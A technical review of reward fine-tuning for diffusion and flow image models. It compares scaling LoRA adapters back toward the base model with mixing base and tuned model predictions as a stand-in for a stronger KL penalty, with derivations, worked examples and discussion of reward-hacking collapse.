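# Scaling Down LoRA Adapters and Interpolating Back Toward the Base Diffusion Model After Reward Fine-Tuning

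## Reward fine-tuning, low-rank adapters and the adapter scale

Reward fine-tuning is a second round of training for an image generator. The first round, pretraining, trains a neural network to imitate a very large collection of captioned images. The second trains it to produce images that earn a high reward, which is a score from an automatic judge, such as an estimate of how much people would like the image. The generator is called the base model before the second round and the tuned model after it. Tuned models earn more reward, but they often produce less varied images, and some exploit flaws in the judge.

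One remedy, applied after training, takes little compute. An engineer multiplies the change that fine-tuning made to the network's weights by a number between zero and one, which gives a model partway between the base model and the tuned model. If the change is stored as a LoRA adapter, a compact add-on to the weights, this only requires lowering one setting, the adapter scale. The main alternatives are to run both models and average their predictions, or to penalize drift away from the base model during training.

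### From noise to an image

During pretraining, a diffusion model practises on images with noise mixed into them. Training software takes a clean image x₀ and random Gaussian noise ε and forms

x_t = a_t·x₀ + s_t·ε

where the fixed numbers a_t and s_t set how much image and how much noise there is at noise level t. The network receives x_t, t and the text prompt, and learns to predict ε. (In most current systems x is a compressed version of the picture, and a separate decoder turns it into pixels.)

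Generation runs the other way. It starts from pure noise and repeats a short routine, the denoising step. Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023), in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, used 50 such steps with a deterministic sampler called DDIM. Each step goes as follows:

1. The network predicts the noise in x_t. Call the prediction ε̂.
2. Removing that noise gives a guess at the finished image: x̂₀ = (x_t − s_t·ε̂)/a_t.
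3. The sampler puts a smaller amount of the same noise back: x_(t−1) = a_(t−1)·x̂₀ + s_(t−1)·ε̂.

Early guesses are blurry because many images are compatible with a very noisy x_t, and the best prediction is close to their average. The guesses sharpen as the noise level falls. With a deterministic sampler, the only randomness is the initial noise, so the random seed and the prompt determine the image.

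Flow models, which are newer, use the straight path x_t = (1−t)·x₀ + t·ε, and their networks predict the velocity along it, ε − x₀. The sampler follows that velocity backward from t = 1 (noise) to t = 0 (image). Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the base model in much of the recent work, is a flow model.

Each of these predictions determines the score (unrelated to a reward score), which is the gradient of log p_t(x_t), where p_t is the distribution of noisy images at level t. The score points in the direction in which a small change to x_t raises its log probability fastest. For a noise-predicting network, the score is −ε̂/s_t, with a minus sign because the predicted noise points away from plausible images. For a flow model with velocity v, it is −x_t/t − ((1−t)/t)·v. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) shows that noise, clean-image, score and velocity predictions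 can be converted into one another by fixed formulas. Changing a network's predictions therefore changes its score, and averaging two models' noise predictions also averages their scores.

### Two ways to train on a reward

Reward fine-tuning adjusts the weights to raise the average reward of finished images over many prompts and many draws of initial noise. Every denoising step is differentiable, so if the reward is differentiable too, the chain rule gives its gradient with respect to the weights through the sampling loop. Clark and colleagues named fine-tuning with this gradient DRaFT (Direct Reward Fine-Tuning). Backpropagating through all 50 steps works poorly because the gradients explode as the chain gets longer. On the HPSv2 reward, described below, base Stable Diffusion 1.4 scored 0.270, full backpropagation reached 0.303, and backpropagation through only the last step reached 0.347.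 The learned change still acts on the whole process. When Clark and colleagues switched the adapter on for only the last few steps, the images barely changed; it had to be on for at least 10 to 20 steps to alter them substantially.

The other method is policy-gradient reinforcement learning, which needs the reward's value but not its gradient. *DPOK* (Fan, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) treats generation as a sequence of decisions. The state is the current noisy image plus the prompt, the action is choosing the next, slightly cleaner image, and the reward is given once, at the end. Training raises the log probability of the steps that led to well-rewarded images, in proportion to the reward.

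Flow models are difficult to train this way because a deterministic sampler gives no alternative steps to choose among. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu et al., 2025) solves this by adding fresh noise at each step and correcting the velocity so that the distribution of images at every noise level stays the same. For each prompt, the method generates 24 images and normalizes their rewards by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. It then makes the steps that led to above-average images more probable and the others less so. To save time, it generates training images in 10 denoising steps, compared with 40 for evaluation. The method raised Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's score on GenEval, a test of whether images contain what the prompt asked for, from 63% to 95%.

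Flow-GRPO is no longer the fastest method of its type. *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (Passaro, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes newer methods that treat the finished image as a single decision and approximate its likelihood with a lower bound. Reported speedups reach about 50 times at comparable reward.

### The rewards, and how models exploit them

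Most rewards in this literature are neural networks trained to predict human judgments. The LAION aesthetic predictor, a small network on top of CLIP (a model that matches images with captions), rates images from 1 to 10 without using the prompt. Human Preference Score v2 (HPSv2) and PickScore do use the prompt. Both are CLIP models trained further on people's choices between two images for the same prompt. Annotators made the choices for HPSv2, while PickScore's came from users of a web app who rated images they had generated themselves. ImageReward, which Fan and colleagues used, was also trained on a large set of human assessments.

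GenEval instead uses an object detector to check the picture for the objects, counts, colours and positions in the prompt. As a training reward it gives partial credit, so a picture with three giraffes scores 1 − 1/4 = 0.75 for counting when the prompt specifies four.

Reward hacking occurs when the reward rises without the improvement it was meant to measure. Clark and colleagues saw this when they tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 on the LAION aesthetic predictor with 45 prompts, each the name of a common animal. The images improved at first, but the model then collapsed to producing very similar high-reward images. Randomly disabling as many as 95% of the aesthetic classifier's units during training did not prevent this. Adding a bonus for dissimilar images restored some variety, but it lowered the aesthetic score and could make the images overly stylized.

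The collapse also appears under reinforcement learning, and the symptoms depend on the reward. Liu and colleagues trained a model with GenEval as the reward and no penalty on drift. It scored 0.95 on GenEval, but its score on DeQA, an automatic measure of image quality, fell from 4.07 to 2.77. With PickScore as the reward, quality measures held up, but different seeds gave nearly identical pictures. In *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?*, Zhang and Liu (2026) examined the penalty-free GenEval model and found the same pale background in every image.

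Some loss of diversity is harmless, though. Zhang and Liu point out that wrong images differ from one another in many ways, so a model that gets more prompts right will look less diverse for that reason alone.

A common check is a held-out reward, a second reward model that was not used in training. Clark and colleagues, for example, tuned on HPSv2 and then measured PickScore. The check is imperfect. These two rewards started from the same CLIP model and probably miss some of the same flaws, and Liu and colleagues suspect that a similar overlap explains the good quality scores in their PickScore run. A reward that scores one image at a time also cannot measure whether all the images are alike.

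### KL divergence and the regularized optimum

The standard way to express "stay close to the base model" is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a tuned distribution p and a base distribution p_base over finished images, it is the average, over images x drawn from p, of the log ratio of the two probabilities:

KL(p ‖ p_base) = E_p[log p(x) − log p_base(x)]

The divergence is zero when the distributions agree, and it becomes large when the tuned model often produces images that the base model almost never would. It increases more slowly when the tuned model loses variety. If the tuned model reproduces the base distribution faithfully, but only on a subset of images that held a fraction f of the base model's probability, the divergence is log(1/f). Losing half of the base model's probability therefore gives a divergence of 0.69, and losing 99.9% gives only 6.9.

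KL-regularized fine-tuning maximizes the average reward minus a penalty:

E_p[r(x)] − β·KL(p ‖ p_base)

The KL coefficient β sets the price of drift. If p could be any distribution at all, this problem would have an exact solution:

p_opt(x) = p_base(x)·exp(r(x)/β) / Z

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. *Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* (2026) has a short proof for β = 1, and the general case is no harder. Substituting the definition of p_opt turns the objective into β·log Z − β·KL(p ‖ p_opt). The first term does not depend on p, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the maximum comes exactly when p equals p_opt.

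The optimum reweights the base model's images according to their reward. If the base model produces two images equally often and their rewards differ by one point, the better one gets 73% of their combined probability at β = 1, 88% at β = 0.5, and 99.995% at β = 0.1. As β approaches zero, all the probability moves to the highest-reward images that the base model can produce. Plain reward maximization has no term for variety, so a model that produces one top-scoring image for each prompt is optimal, and the collapse in DRaFT is not really a malfunction of the optimizer.

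In practice, nobody can compute the KL divergence between finished images, because the probability of a finished image depends on every denoising path that could lead to it. Fan and colleagues proved that the sum of the divergences at the individual denoising steps is an upper bound, and training penalizes that sum instead. When each step adds Gaussian noise of a fixed size, as in Flow-GRPO, the divergence at one step is the squared difference between the two models' velocity predictions, times a known factor, so the penalty takes little compute. But as Passaro and colleagues note, it penalizes changes to the denoising steps even when the distribution of finished images stays the same.

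### The LoRA adapter and its scale

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) fine-tunes a large network without retraining all of it. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) proposed it for language models in *LoRA*, and both Clark and colleagues and Liu and colleagues used it for reward fine-tuning. LoRA freezes a d × k weight matrix W₀ of the base model and trains two thin matrices beside it, B (d × r) and A (r × k). The rank r is small, and in this section's remaining formulas r means the rank, not the reward. With d = k = 1,000 and r = 32, the adapter has 64,000 trainable numbers, compared with a million in the full matrix.

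With the adapter scale λ included, the weights are

W = W₀ + λ·(α/r)·BA

The α in this formula is a LoRA constant that engineers fix before training. Hu and colleagues found that tuning it has roughly the same effect as tuning the learning rate. Liu and colleagues used α = 64 and r = 32, so their tuned model multiplies the product BA by 2. The adapter scale λ is a separate number that the user picks after training. At λ = 1 the formula gives the tuned model, whatever the value of α, and at λ = 0 it gives the base model. Training starts at the base model because B is initially all zeros.

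Setting the adapter scale is the same operation as weight interpolation. The tuned weights are W₀ + (α/r)·BA, so

(1−λ)·W₀ + λ·(W₀ + (α/r)·BA) = W₀ + λ·(α/r)·BA

This holds for the whole network when every adapted layer uses the same λ and fine-tuning changed nothing except the adapter. Hu and colleagues also note that the product can be added into W₀ and the result stored, so that the model runs as fast as the original. This works for any λ, so a scaled-down model needs no extra compute to run. However, the interpolation is linear only in the weights. A network passes its input through many nonlinear layers, and the sampler calls the network dozens of times, so λ = 0.5 is not guaranteed to give images halfway between the two models'.

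For example, let r = 1 and α = 2, so α/r = 2. Let B be a column with entries 1 and 2, and let A be a row with entries 0.5 and −0.5.

| Matrix | Top row | Bottom row |
|---|---|---|
| W₀, the base model | 2, 0 | 1, 3 |
| (α/r)·BA, the learned change | 1, −1 | 2, −2 |
| W at λ = 1, the tuned model | 3, −1 | 3, 1 |
| W at λ = 0.5 | 2.5, −0.5 | 2, 2 |
| W after halving both A and B | 2.25, −0.25 | 1.5, 2.5 |

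The row for λ = 0.5 is the plain average of the base and tuned matrices. The last row halves both A and B, which multiplies their product, the learned change, by 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the result is the model at λ = 0.25. In general, multiplying both matrices by c gives λ = c².

In the literature, "scaling the LoRA weights" could mean multiplying the product BA by a scalar or multiplying each matrix by it. Clark and colleagues, who introduced this scaling for reward-tuned image models, write of multiplying the LoRA parameters by a scalar, and they scaled one of their models by 0.75. The adapter scale λ was 0.75 if that number multiplied the product, and about 0.56 if it multiplied each matrix. Both readings give a model on the same line between the base and tuned models, so the images alone would not show which one applied. The safe convention is to let λ multiply the product BA, or equivalently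 to scale only one of the two matrices. Averaging two adapters requires the same care, because averaging their products generally gives a different result from averaging their matrices and then multiplying.

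## The case for shrinking the adapter after training

It is hard to know before training how far a model should move toward a reward. Researchers who favour scaling the adapter argue that this can be decided afterward, because one run yields every model on the line between the base model and the tuned model. After training at full strength, an engineer compares images from several adapter scales and keeps the scale whose images look best.

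With a KL penalty, the engineer has to fix the coefficient before training starts, so each new value requires another run. In *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues (2024) tried eight coefficients, each with four hours of training on eight H100 GPUs, for a total of 256 GPU-hours for one combination of base model and reward. Trying eight scales of a trained adapter takes only the time needed to generate the images.

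Sampling takes no extra compute either, since the engineer can merge the scaled adapter into the base weights. Clark and colleagues point out that combining the predictions of separate models makes generation time grow with the number of models.

The scale can also differ between users or prompts. Clark and colleagues trained one model on a weighted sum of PickScore, HPSv2 and the aesthetic score, and found that it sometimes drew detailed pictures even when the prompt asked for a simple style. A user could lower the scale for those prompts and leave it high for the rest. (A service that changes the scale with every prompt would probably keep the adapter separate from the base weights, which adds a little arithmetic in each adapted layer.)

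### Scaling in DRaFT and ShortFT

Clark and colleagues demonstrated the procedure with two DRaFT adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.4, one trained on HPSv2 and the other on PickScore. They multiplied each adapter by various numbers below one and generated images at each setting. They report that the images change smoothly between the base model's output and the fine-tuned model's, and they describe the change as semantic. The content and style of the picture shift gradually, rather than one picture fading into another.

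The evidence that images change smoothly with the adapter's scale is a set of examples. They show that intermediate scales give usable images, which was not guaranteed, but they don't show how scale affects variety. Images from different seeds can become alike even if each one changes gradually with the scale, and detecting this requires comparing images from many seeds.

Clark and colleagues suggest that people could use the scale much as they now use guidance strength. Classifier-free guidance is a standard way to make images follow the prompt. At each denoising step the network predicts the noise twice, once with the prompt and once without it, and the sampler combines the two:

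(1 + w)·ε̂(with prompt) − w·ε̂(without prompt)

Users could set the adapter scale when generating, without retraining, as they do with the guidance weight w. Scaling the adapter changes the model's weights and requires no extra predictions, whereas guidance combines two predictions at each step. A scale between 0 and 1 also interpolates between the base and fine-tuned models, both of which the user can inspect, while guidance extrapolates past the with-prompt prediction.

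Clark and colleagues also used scaling for their showcase images. They published unselected samples from one model tuned only on HPSv2 and another tuned only on PickScore, and acknowledged that both had lost diversity and photorealism. They scaled the combined-reward model's adapter by 0.75 and said this mitigated the overfitting. The samples don't isolate the effect of scaling, because the third model was also tuned on a different reward and trained for twice as long. In a separate test, Clark and colleagues found that scaling worked better than a KL penalty or early stopping.

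Later work on reward gradients adopted the practice. *ShortFT* (Guo, Cui and colleagues, 2025) tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 by replacing stretches of the denoising chain with a faster, distilled model during training, so the gradient passed through fewer steps. This raised the HPSv2 score from 26.91 to 35.97 (on a scale 100 times the one used above). *ShortFT* also trained several adapters, one that acts throughout the first, noisiest segment of denoising and others that act at a single step at the end of each later segment.

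The supplement to *ShortFT* shows that scaling still works with this arrangement. For HPSv2 and PickScore, it includes rows of images that change gradually from the base model's output to the tuned model's. Other galleries use a factor of 0.75 "to reduce reward overfitting", the same value and reason given by Clark and colleagues. The supplement gives no reward or diversity scores at reduced scales, so 0.75 may just be a default passed from one project to the next. Its reuse is evidence that practitioners find scaling useful, but not that 0.75 is a good value.

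### Earlier work on classifiers and language models

Clark and colleagues credit the idea to *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2021), which studied image classification rather than generation. Wortsman and colleagues started with CLIP, which can classify a photo without task-specific training by matching it to captions such as "a photo of a lemon". Fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photos, made it more accurate on ImageNet but less accurate on other kinds of pictures. Their method, WiSE-FT, averages the weights from before and after fine-tuning.

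They measured accuracy on ImageNet and on five shifted test sets, which included sketches, paintings and sculptures, and objects in unusual scenes. The table gives their results for a large CLIP model, where λ is the fine-tuned weights' share in the interpolation.

| λ | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Average accuracy on five shifted sets (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (before fine-tuning) | 76.6 | 73.4 |
| 0.35 | 85.7 | 77.4 |
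| 0.5 | 86.8 | 76.9 |
| 0.75 | 87.0 | 74.1 |
| 1 (after fine-tuning) | 86.2 | 68.6 |

The model at λ = 0.5 beat both endpoints on both measures, and its scores were far above the endpoint averages of 81.4% and 71.0%. The hope behind adapter scaling is that a partial step back toward the base model will likewise recover most of what fine-tuning damaged and give up little of what it gained.

Wortsman and colleagues note that averaging the weights of two neural networks trained from separate random starts gives accuracy no better than chance. Averaging can work when the networks share part of their training, as a fine-tuned model and its starting point do. A reward-tuned generator and its base model also meet this condition, which makes the visual results in DRaFT less surprising. The comparison is limited, though, because Wortsman and colleagues trained on correct labels, whereas a reward model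 can give high scores to bad images. Classification accuracy also doesn't measure anything like the variety of images a generator produces from one prompt.

In *WARP*, Ramé, Ferret and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to reinforcement learning for language models, using Gemma 7B. They trained several copies of the model separately on the same reward, merged them, and then interpolated from the merged model back toward the starting point, a step they called linear interpolation towards initialization. They measured each interpolated model's reward and its KL divergence from the starting model. Both fell as the merged model's share decreased, but at the same divergence, the interpolated models had higher reward than checkpoints from ordinary reinforcement learning.

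This setting is closer to reward tuning of image generators, because it involves a learned reward and measures drift in the outputs. However, the upper end of the curve merged several runs, so the improvement can't be credited to the interpolation alone. Ramé and colleagues used a point partway along the curve to start the next round. Each round needs several training runs, so the method lacks the main advantage of adapter scaling.

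Both studies are now history, done on models that have long been superseded. Later researchers have kept using the operation, mostly outside image generation:

- *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* applied WiSE-FT to language models after supervised fine-tuning, in order to combine the varied answers of early checkpoints with the accuracy of late ones. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) reports that the averaged model was more likely to solve problems from AIME24, a mathematics competition, at least once in several attempts. That measure rewards variety as well as accuracy.
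- *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) describes using the interpolation from WARP to pick the starting point for each new round of training. The concern is that a model carried over whole from the last round may bring along bad behaviour that further training can't remove.
- *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) describes interpolating the judge and not the generator. The experiment mixes the weights of a vision-language model from before and after its training as an image reward model.

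### The penalty lemma

DRaFT introduced scaling as an empirical trick. Jena and colleagues later offered a theoretical explanation, a lemma that the scaled-down model solves a penalized version of the original training problem. If the lemma holds, scaling an adapter gives the same model as training with a penalty, without retraining.

To state the lemma, let θ stand for all the weights of the model, and let f(θ) be the average reward with its sign reversed, so that training minimizes f. The base model is θ_base, the learned weight change is Δ, and the tuned model is θ_tuned = θ_base + Δ. The number α ≥ 0 is the strength of the penalty (it has nothing to do with the LoRA constant α). The derivation has five steps:

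1. Suppose that training reached a minimum of f, and that f is shaped like a bowl around it. The slope at the bottom is zero, so f(θ) ≈ f(θ_tuned) + ½(θ − θ_tuned)ᵀH(θ − θ_tuned). Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which records how steeply the bowl curves in each direction.
2. Add a penalty for distance from the base model, with the same matrix inside it: (α/2)(θ − θ_base)ᵀH(θ − θ_base).
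3. At the minimum of the sum, the gradient is zero: H(θ − θ_tuned) + αH(θ − θ_base) = 0.
4. If the bowl curves upward in every direction, H has an inverse and cancels, leaving (1 + α)θ = θ_tuned + αθ_base.
5. Substituting θ_tuned = θ_base + Δ gives θ = θ_base + Δ/(1 + α).

The last line is the tuned model with its adapter scaled by λ = 1/(1 + α). A penalty of strength 1 corresponds to a scale of 0.5, and a strength of 1/3 corresponds to 0.75. (The published proof omits the factor ½ in both places, which doesn't affect the result as long as the two match.)

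The same approximation gives another argument for scaling, which Jena and colleagues do not make. If the bowl shape holds all the way back to the base model, scaling the adapter by λ loses a fraction (1 − λ)² of the reward gain. The bottom of the bowl is nearly flat, so the first part of the way back loses little reward. A scale of 0.75 would remove a quarter of the weight change but only about 6% of the reward gain. At 0.5, the loss would be 25%.

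### Problems with the lemma

Jena and colleagues state the lemma for an L2 penalty, the squared distance ‖θ − θ_base‖², but their proof uses a penalty weighted by H, as they acknowledge in the discussion after it. The two penalties give different models. Under the L2 penalty with strength α, a direction in which f has curvature h keeps a fraction h/(h + α) of its learned change. At strength 1, a direction with curvature 10 keeps 0.91 of its change and one with curvature 0.1 keeps 0.09, whereas scaling by 0.5 keeps half of the change in both.

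A small calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose that training moved the weights by one unit in each of those two directions. The L2 solution loses 0.08 units of reward relative to the tuned model. A scaled adapter at the same distance from the base model has λ ≈ 0.65 and loses 0.63, nearly eight times as much. The L2 penalty keeps the changes that earn reward and drops the ones that earn almost nothing, while scaling cuts both alike. The numbers are invented, but within the bowl approximation no model at a given weight distance from the base can have more reward than the L2 solution. (Whether weight distance is the right thing to limit is another matter.)

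The penalty that does match scaling is also a strange choice. It heavily penalizes changes that strongly affect the reward, but hardly penalizes those that barely affect it. Yet changes the reward doesn't measure, such as the uniform pale background in the penalty-free GenEval model, are a large part of the worry about reward tuning. If moving in some direction didn't affect the reward at all, the weighted penalty would be zero there, and any amount of drift would solve the penalized problem equally well. Scaling does shrink such drift, but the penalty in the lemma doesn't justify shrinking it.

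The proof works because the weighting by H lets H cancel in step 4. So the lemma establishes that some penalty leads to the scaled model, but not that anyone would have chosen that penalty.

Wortsman and colleagues had already compared interpolation with a plain L2 penalty. They fine-tuned a smaller CLIP model with a penalty on squared distance from the starting weights, tried different strengths, and plotted accuracy on ImageNet against accuracy on the shifted sets. No strength matched the best curve from interpolation. This is further evidence that the two methods are not equivalent, though this time interpolation did better. The result doesn't contradict the calculation above, because that calculation concerns only the training objective and the experiment measured accuracy on new images. But it does suggest that the practical case for interpolation may be stronger than the case based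 on the lemma.

The other difficulty is the minimum in step 1. Clark and colleagues trained for a fixed 2,000 or 10,000 steps, and Jena and colleagues for a fixed four hours, and neither schedule ensures that the slope has reached zero. If a slope g remains where training stopped, the penalized solution becomes

θ = θ_base + (Δ − H⁻¹g)/(1 + α)

The extra term points from where training stopped to the minimum, which training never reached. The penalized solution therefore lies between the base model and that minimum, and it is generally not on the line that scaling follows.

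Even a fully converged run might not satisfy the condition. Clark and colleagues used weight decay, which pulls the adapter toward zero, so their training would converge where that pull balances the reward rather than where the slope of f is zero. The adapter's low rank causes a similar problem. Even if training finds the best rank-32 weight change, for example, the reward could still rise if the weights could move in directions the adapter cannot reach.

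Most engineers also don't want to reach the minimum for an unpenalized reward. Jena and colleagues also prove that, with no limit on what the model can produce, the model at this minimum collapses completely onto top-scoring images. A real adapter may never get that far, but longer training moves it closer. An engineer who stops while the images are still varied probably hasn't reached the minimum that the lemma requires.

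## The case for mixing the two models' predictions instead of their weights

Scaling the adapter corresponds to a penalty that few engineers would choose. Researchers who favour mixing predictions start instead from the penalty that reward fine-tuning normally uses, the KL divergence from the base model. They aim to generate the images that the tuned model would have produced if it had been trained with a larger KL coefficient, without retraining it.

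At each denoising step, the sampler runs the base model and the tuned model on the same noisy image and averages their outputs, leaving both sets of weights unchanged. Unlike weight averaging, this doesn't require the two models to share any training. They only have to work on the same kind of compressed image at the same noise levels.

### The geometric mixture

Suppose that the tuned model is exactly the KL-regularized optimum for a coefficient β:

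p_tuned(x) = p_base(x)·exp(r(x)/β) / Z

Dividing both sides by p_base(x) shows that exp(r(x)/β) equals p_tuned(x)/p_base(x), up to the constant Z. The two models' probabilities therefore determine the reward, apart from an added constant. The optimum for a coefficient of β/λ needs exp(λ·r(x)/β) instead, which is the same ratio raised to the power λ. Substituting it gives

p_(β/λ)(x) ∝ p_base(x)·(p_tuned(x)/p_base(x))^λ = p_base(x)^(1−λ)·p_tuned(x)^λ

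This is the geometric mixture of the two models, where λ is now the tuned model's share. Setting λ = 0.5 corresponds to doubling the KL coefficient, and setting λ = 2 to halving it.

Suppose the base model draws two types of image equally often, and tuning reduces one to 1%. At λ = 0.5, the rare type gets a weight of √(0.5 × 0.01) ≈ 0.071 and the common type gets √(0.5 × 0.99) ≈ 0.704. After rescaling the weights to add up to one, the rare type's share is about 9%.

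| λ | KL coefficient | Share of the rare type | KL divergence from the base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | infinite | 50% | 0 |
| 0.25 | 4β | 24% | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 2β | 9% | 0.39 |
| 0.75 | 1.33β | 3% | 0.56 |
| 1 | β | 1% | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.5β | 0.01% | 0.69 |

Among all distributions with a given KL divergence from the base model, the regularized optimum has the highest average reward. Sampling exactly from the geometric mixture would therefore give the best possible trade-off between reward and divergence, which adapter scaling does not guarantee.

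Even in theory, the mixture can't bring back a type of image that the tuned model has completely lost, because zero raised to any positive power is still zero. A type that survives in one image out of 100 million returns to only about 0.01% of images at λ = 0.5. After a severe collapse, λ would have to be very small to restore much variety.

The derivation also assumes that training included a KL penalty and reached its optimum. Clark and colleagues trained their main DRaFT models without a KL penalty, so β was zero and β/λ is zero too. The mixture can still be interpreted in that case, but with a different reward. Any tuned model that can produce everything the base model can is the optimum, at a coefficient of 1, for the "implicit reward" log(p_tuned(x)/p_base(x)). This reward is high for images that tuning made more common, for whatever reason. If tuning made pale backgrounds more common,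 the implicit reward favours them. Mixing weakens all such preferences, whether or not they are mistakes.

### Averaging predictions at each denoising step

Language-model researchers used the identity first. A language model outputs a probability for every next token (a word or part of a word), so a program can combine two models' probabilities directly. An image model doesn't output a probability for a finished image, but its noise prediction determines a score, the gradient of a log probability.

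Taking the logarithm of a geometric mixture turns the powers into multipliers, and taking the gradient removes the unknown constant. At any noise level, the score of the mixture is therefore (1−λ) times the base model's score plus λ times the tuned model's score. In terms of noise predictions, the sampler uses

ε̂_mix = (1−λ)·ε̂_base + λ·ε̂_tuned

and then completes the denoising step as usual. For flow models, the same formula applies to velocities.

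Mixing predictions is nearly equivalent to scaling the adapter when the learned weight change is small. The network's output then responds almost linearly to the change, so scaling the adapter by λ moves the prediction about a fraction λ of the way from the base model's to the tuned model's. The methods differ only to the extent that the response is nonlinear, so when it is close to linear, prediction mixing uses more compute to produce nearly the same images.

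However, the formula doesn't sample exactly from the geometric mixture. Exact sampling requires the score of the distribution obtained by geometrically mixing the two models' distributions of finished images and then adding noise. Averaging the predictions gives the score for adding noise first and then mixing, which produces a different distribution.

To see why, suppose the noise in the example with two types of image is strong enough to make an image look like the other type a quarter of the time.

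- Mixing first gives the rare type 9%. Adding the noise then raises its apparent share to about 30%.
- Adding the noise first gives apparent shares of 50% in the base model and 25.5% in the tuned model. Their geometric mixture at λ = 0.5 is about 37%.

An example where each model generates a single number instead of an image shows how the error builds up over a full sampling run. If both models produce bell curves, averaging their predictions is exact when tuning only moved the centre, but not when it also narrowed the curve. Suppose the base model's variance is 1 and the tuned model's is 0.1. The geometric mixture at λ = 0.5 has a variance of 0.18, but a deterministic sampler with averaged predictions ends at 0.32, and the standard sampler that adds fresh noise ends at about 0.26. The deterministic result matches an exact mixture at λ ≈ 0.24. In this example, averaging therefore restores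 more variety than the formula predicts, and the effective KL coefficient is about 4β instead of the nominal 2β. Images have many dimensions and many clusters, so the error for a real model could be larger or smaller. But reward tuning that reduces variety also narrows the distribution, so there is no reason to expect the error to vanish.

Jin, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Alignment Control for Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning Guidance*, give an argument that appears to avoid this problem. Their method uses the averaging formula above and is named for its similarity to classifier-free guidance. They argue that as the noise level approaches zero, the noisy distributions approach the distributions of finished images, so the averaged score approaches the score of the true geometric mixture. They conclude that mixing with weight λ is mathematically equivalent to changing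 the coefficient to β/λ. But the argument applies only to the end of the process, after earlier steps have determined most of the image's content. Among the limitations, they acknowledge that sampling with combined scores need not produce the matching distribution. They also note that GRPO, which they used to train several of their models, has an optimum of a different form from the one they assume.

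### Diffusion Blend's error bound

Cheng, Doudi and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Blend*, analysed the error directly. Their method for adjusting the KL coefficient is called DB-KLA (Diffusion Blend KL Alignment). It averages the drifts, which are the deterministic parts of each update in a sampler that also adds noise:

f_mix = (1−λ)·f_base + λ·f_tuned

The drift is a linear function of the score, so this is again the averaging formula.

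The analysis starts from an exact expression. If the tuned model is the KL-regularized optimum, its score at x_t is the base model's score plus a correction:

∇ log E[exp(r(x₀)/β) | x_t]

The expectation is over all finished images x₀ that the base model could still reach from x_t. Changing the coefficient to β/λ puts a factor of λ inside the exponential, whereas prediction mixing puts it in front of the whole correction. The two results differ because the expectation sits between the logarithm and the exponential and keeps them from cancelling. The difference is known as the Jensen gap. If the logarithm and exponential did cancel, they would leave ∇E[r(x₀)/β | x_t], and the two methods would agree.

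Cheng and colleagues proved that the size of this gap is at most L₁·L₂ + L₃, where

- L₁ measures how strongly the unpredictable part of the final reward changes when x_t changes slightly.
- L₂ is the standard deviation of exp(r(x₀)/β), given x_t, divided by its mean.
- L₃ measures how far the spread of possible rewards changes shape as x_t changes, when it could simply have shifted up or down. It includes a factor of 1 + 1/β.

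In the example with two types of image, exp(r/β) is 99 times larger for the common type than for the rare one. L₂ is 49/50 = 0.98 when the noisy image could still become either type with equal probability, and zero once the type is settled. In general, the approximation is worst early in denoising, when a noisy image could still turn into many different pictures, and improves as the picture emerges. L₂ and L₃ also grow as β shrinks, and Cheng and colleagues caution that the method might fail if a user lowers the coefficient dramatically.

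The error in the mixed prediction is proportional to the difference between λ times the gap at β and the gap at β/λ. The error is zero at λ = 0 and λ = 1, where the sampler runs only one of the two models. Cheng and colleagues didn't estimate the three quantities for a real image model, so the bound shows when mixing should work well but not how well it works in practice.

### Comparisons with retrained models

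A direct test is to retrain the model at the target coefficient and compare. Cheng and colleagues did this with Stable Diffusion 1.5, using DPOK to tune it on ImageReward with β = 0.1 and 25 prompts about coloured objects. They then mixed the tuned model's predictions with the base model's for values of λ up to 2, and trained separate models at the corresponding coefficients. On 1,000 new prompts of the same kind, the average reward from mixing closely followed that of the retrained models, and sample images looked similar. They kept the training set small so that training would converge and the theory's main assumption would have a fair chance of holding. The comparison covers average reward and some example images, but not variety.

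Jin and colleagues checked their formula on a flow model that generates a single number. The base distribution had two peaks, with 70% of the probability in the peak at lower values, and the reward increased slowly with the number. After tuning with β = 0.3, samples from the mixture closely matched the theoretical curves at several values of λ. This is an easy case, because the theoretical optimum still leaves about 30% of the probability in the lower-valued peak and hardly changes the width of either peak. A reward-tuned image model may have lost far more of the base distribution.

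The largest comparison with retrained models is by Manujith, Teoh and colleagues (2026), in *DeRaDiff*. Their derivation treats each denoising step as a draw from a Gaussian. The base model proposes a mean μ₁ and variance σ₁² for the next, slightly cleaner image, and the tuned model proposes μ₂ and σ₂². The geometric mixture of two Gaussians is another Gaussian:

1/σ² = (1−λ)/σ₁² + λ/σ₂²

μ = σ²·[(1−λ)·μ₁/σ₁² + λ·μ₂/σ₂²]

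In a standard sampler the two variances are equal, so the formula reduces to μ = (1−λ)·μ₁ + λ·μ₂ with the variance unchanged. DB-KLA uses the same update in different notation.

The formula is exact for a single step, but chaining exact steps doesn't give the exact mixture of finished images. Rescaling the mixture at each step so that its probabilities sum to one discards a factor of exp(−λ(1−λ)·‖μ₁ − μ₂‖²/(2σ²)). For λ between 0 and 1, this factor is smallest where the two models' predictions differ most, so keeping it would make denoising paths with large differences less likely.

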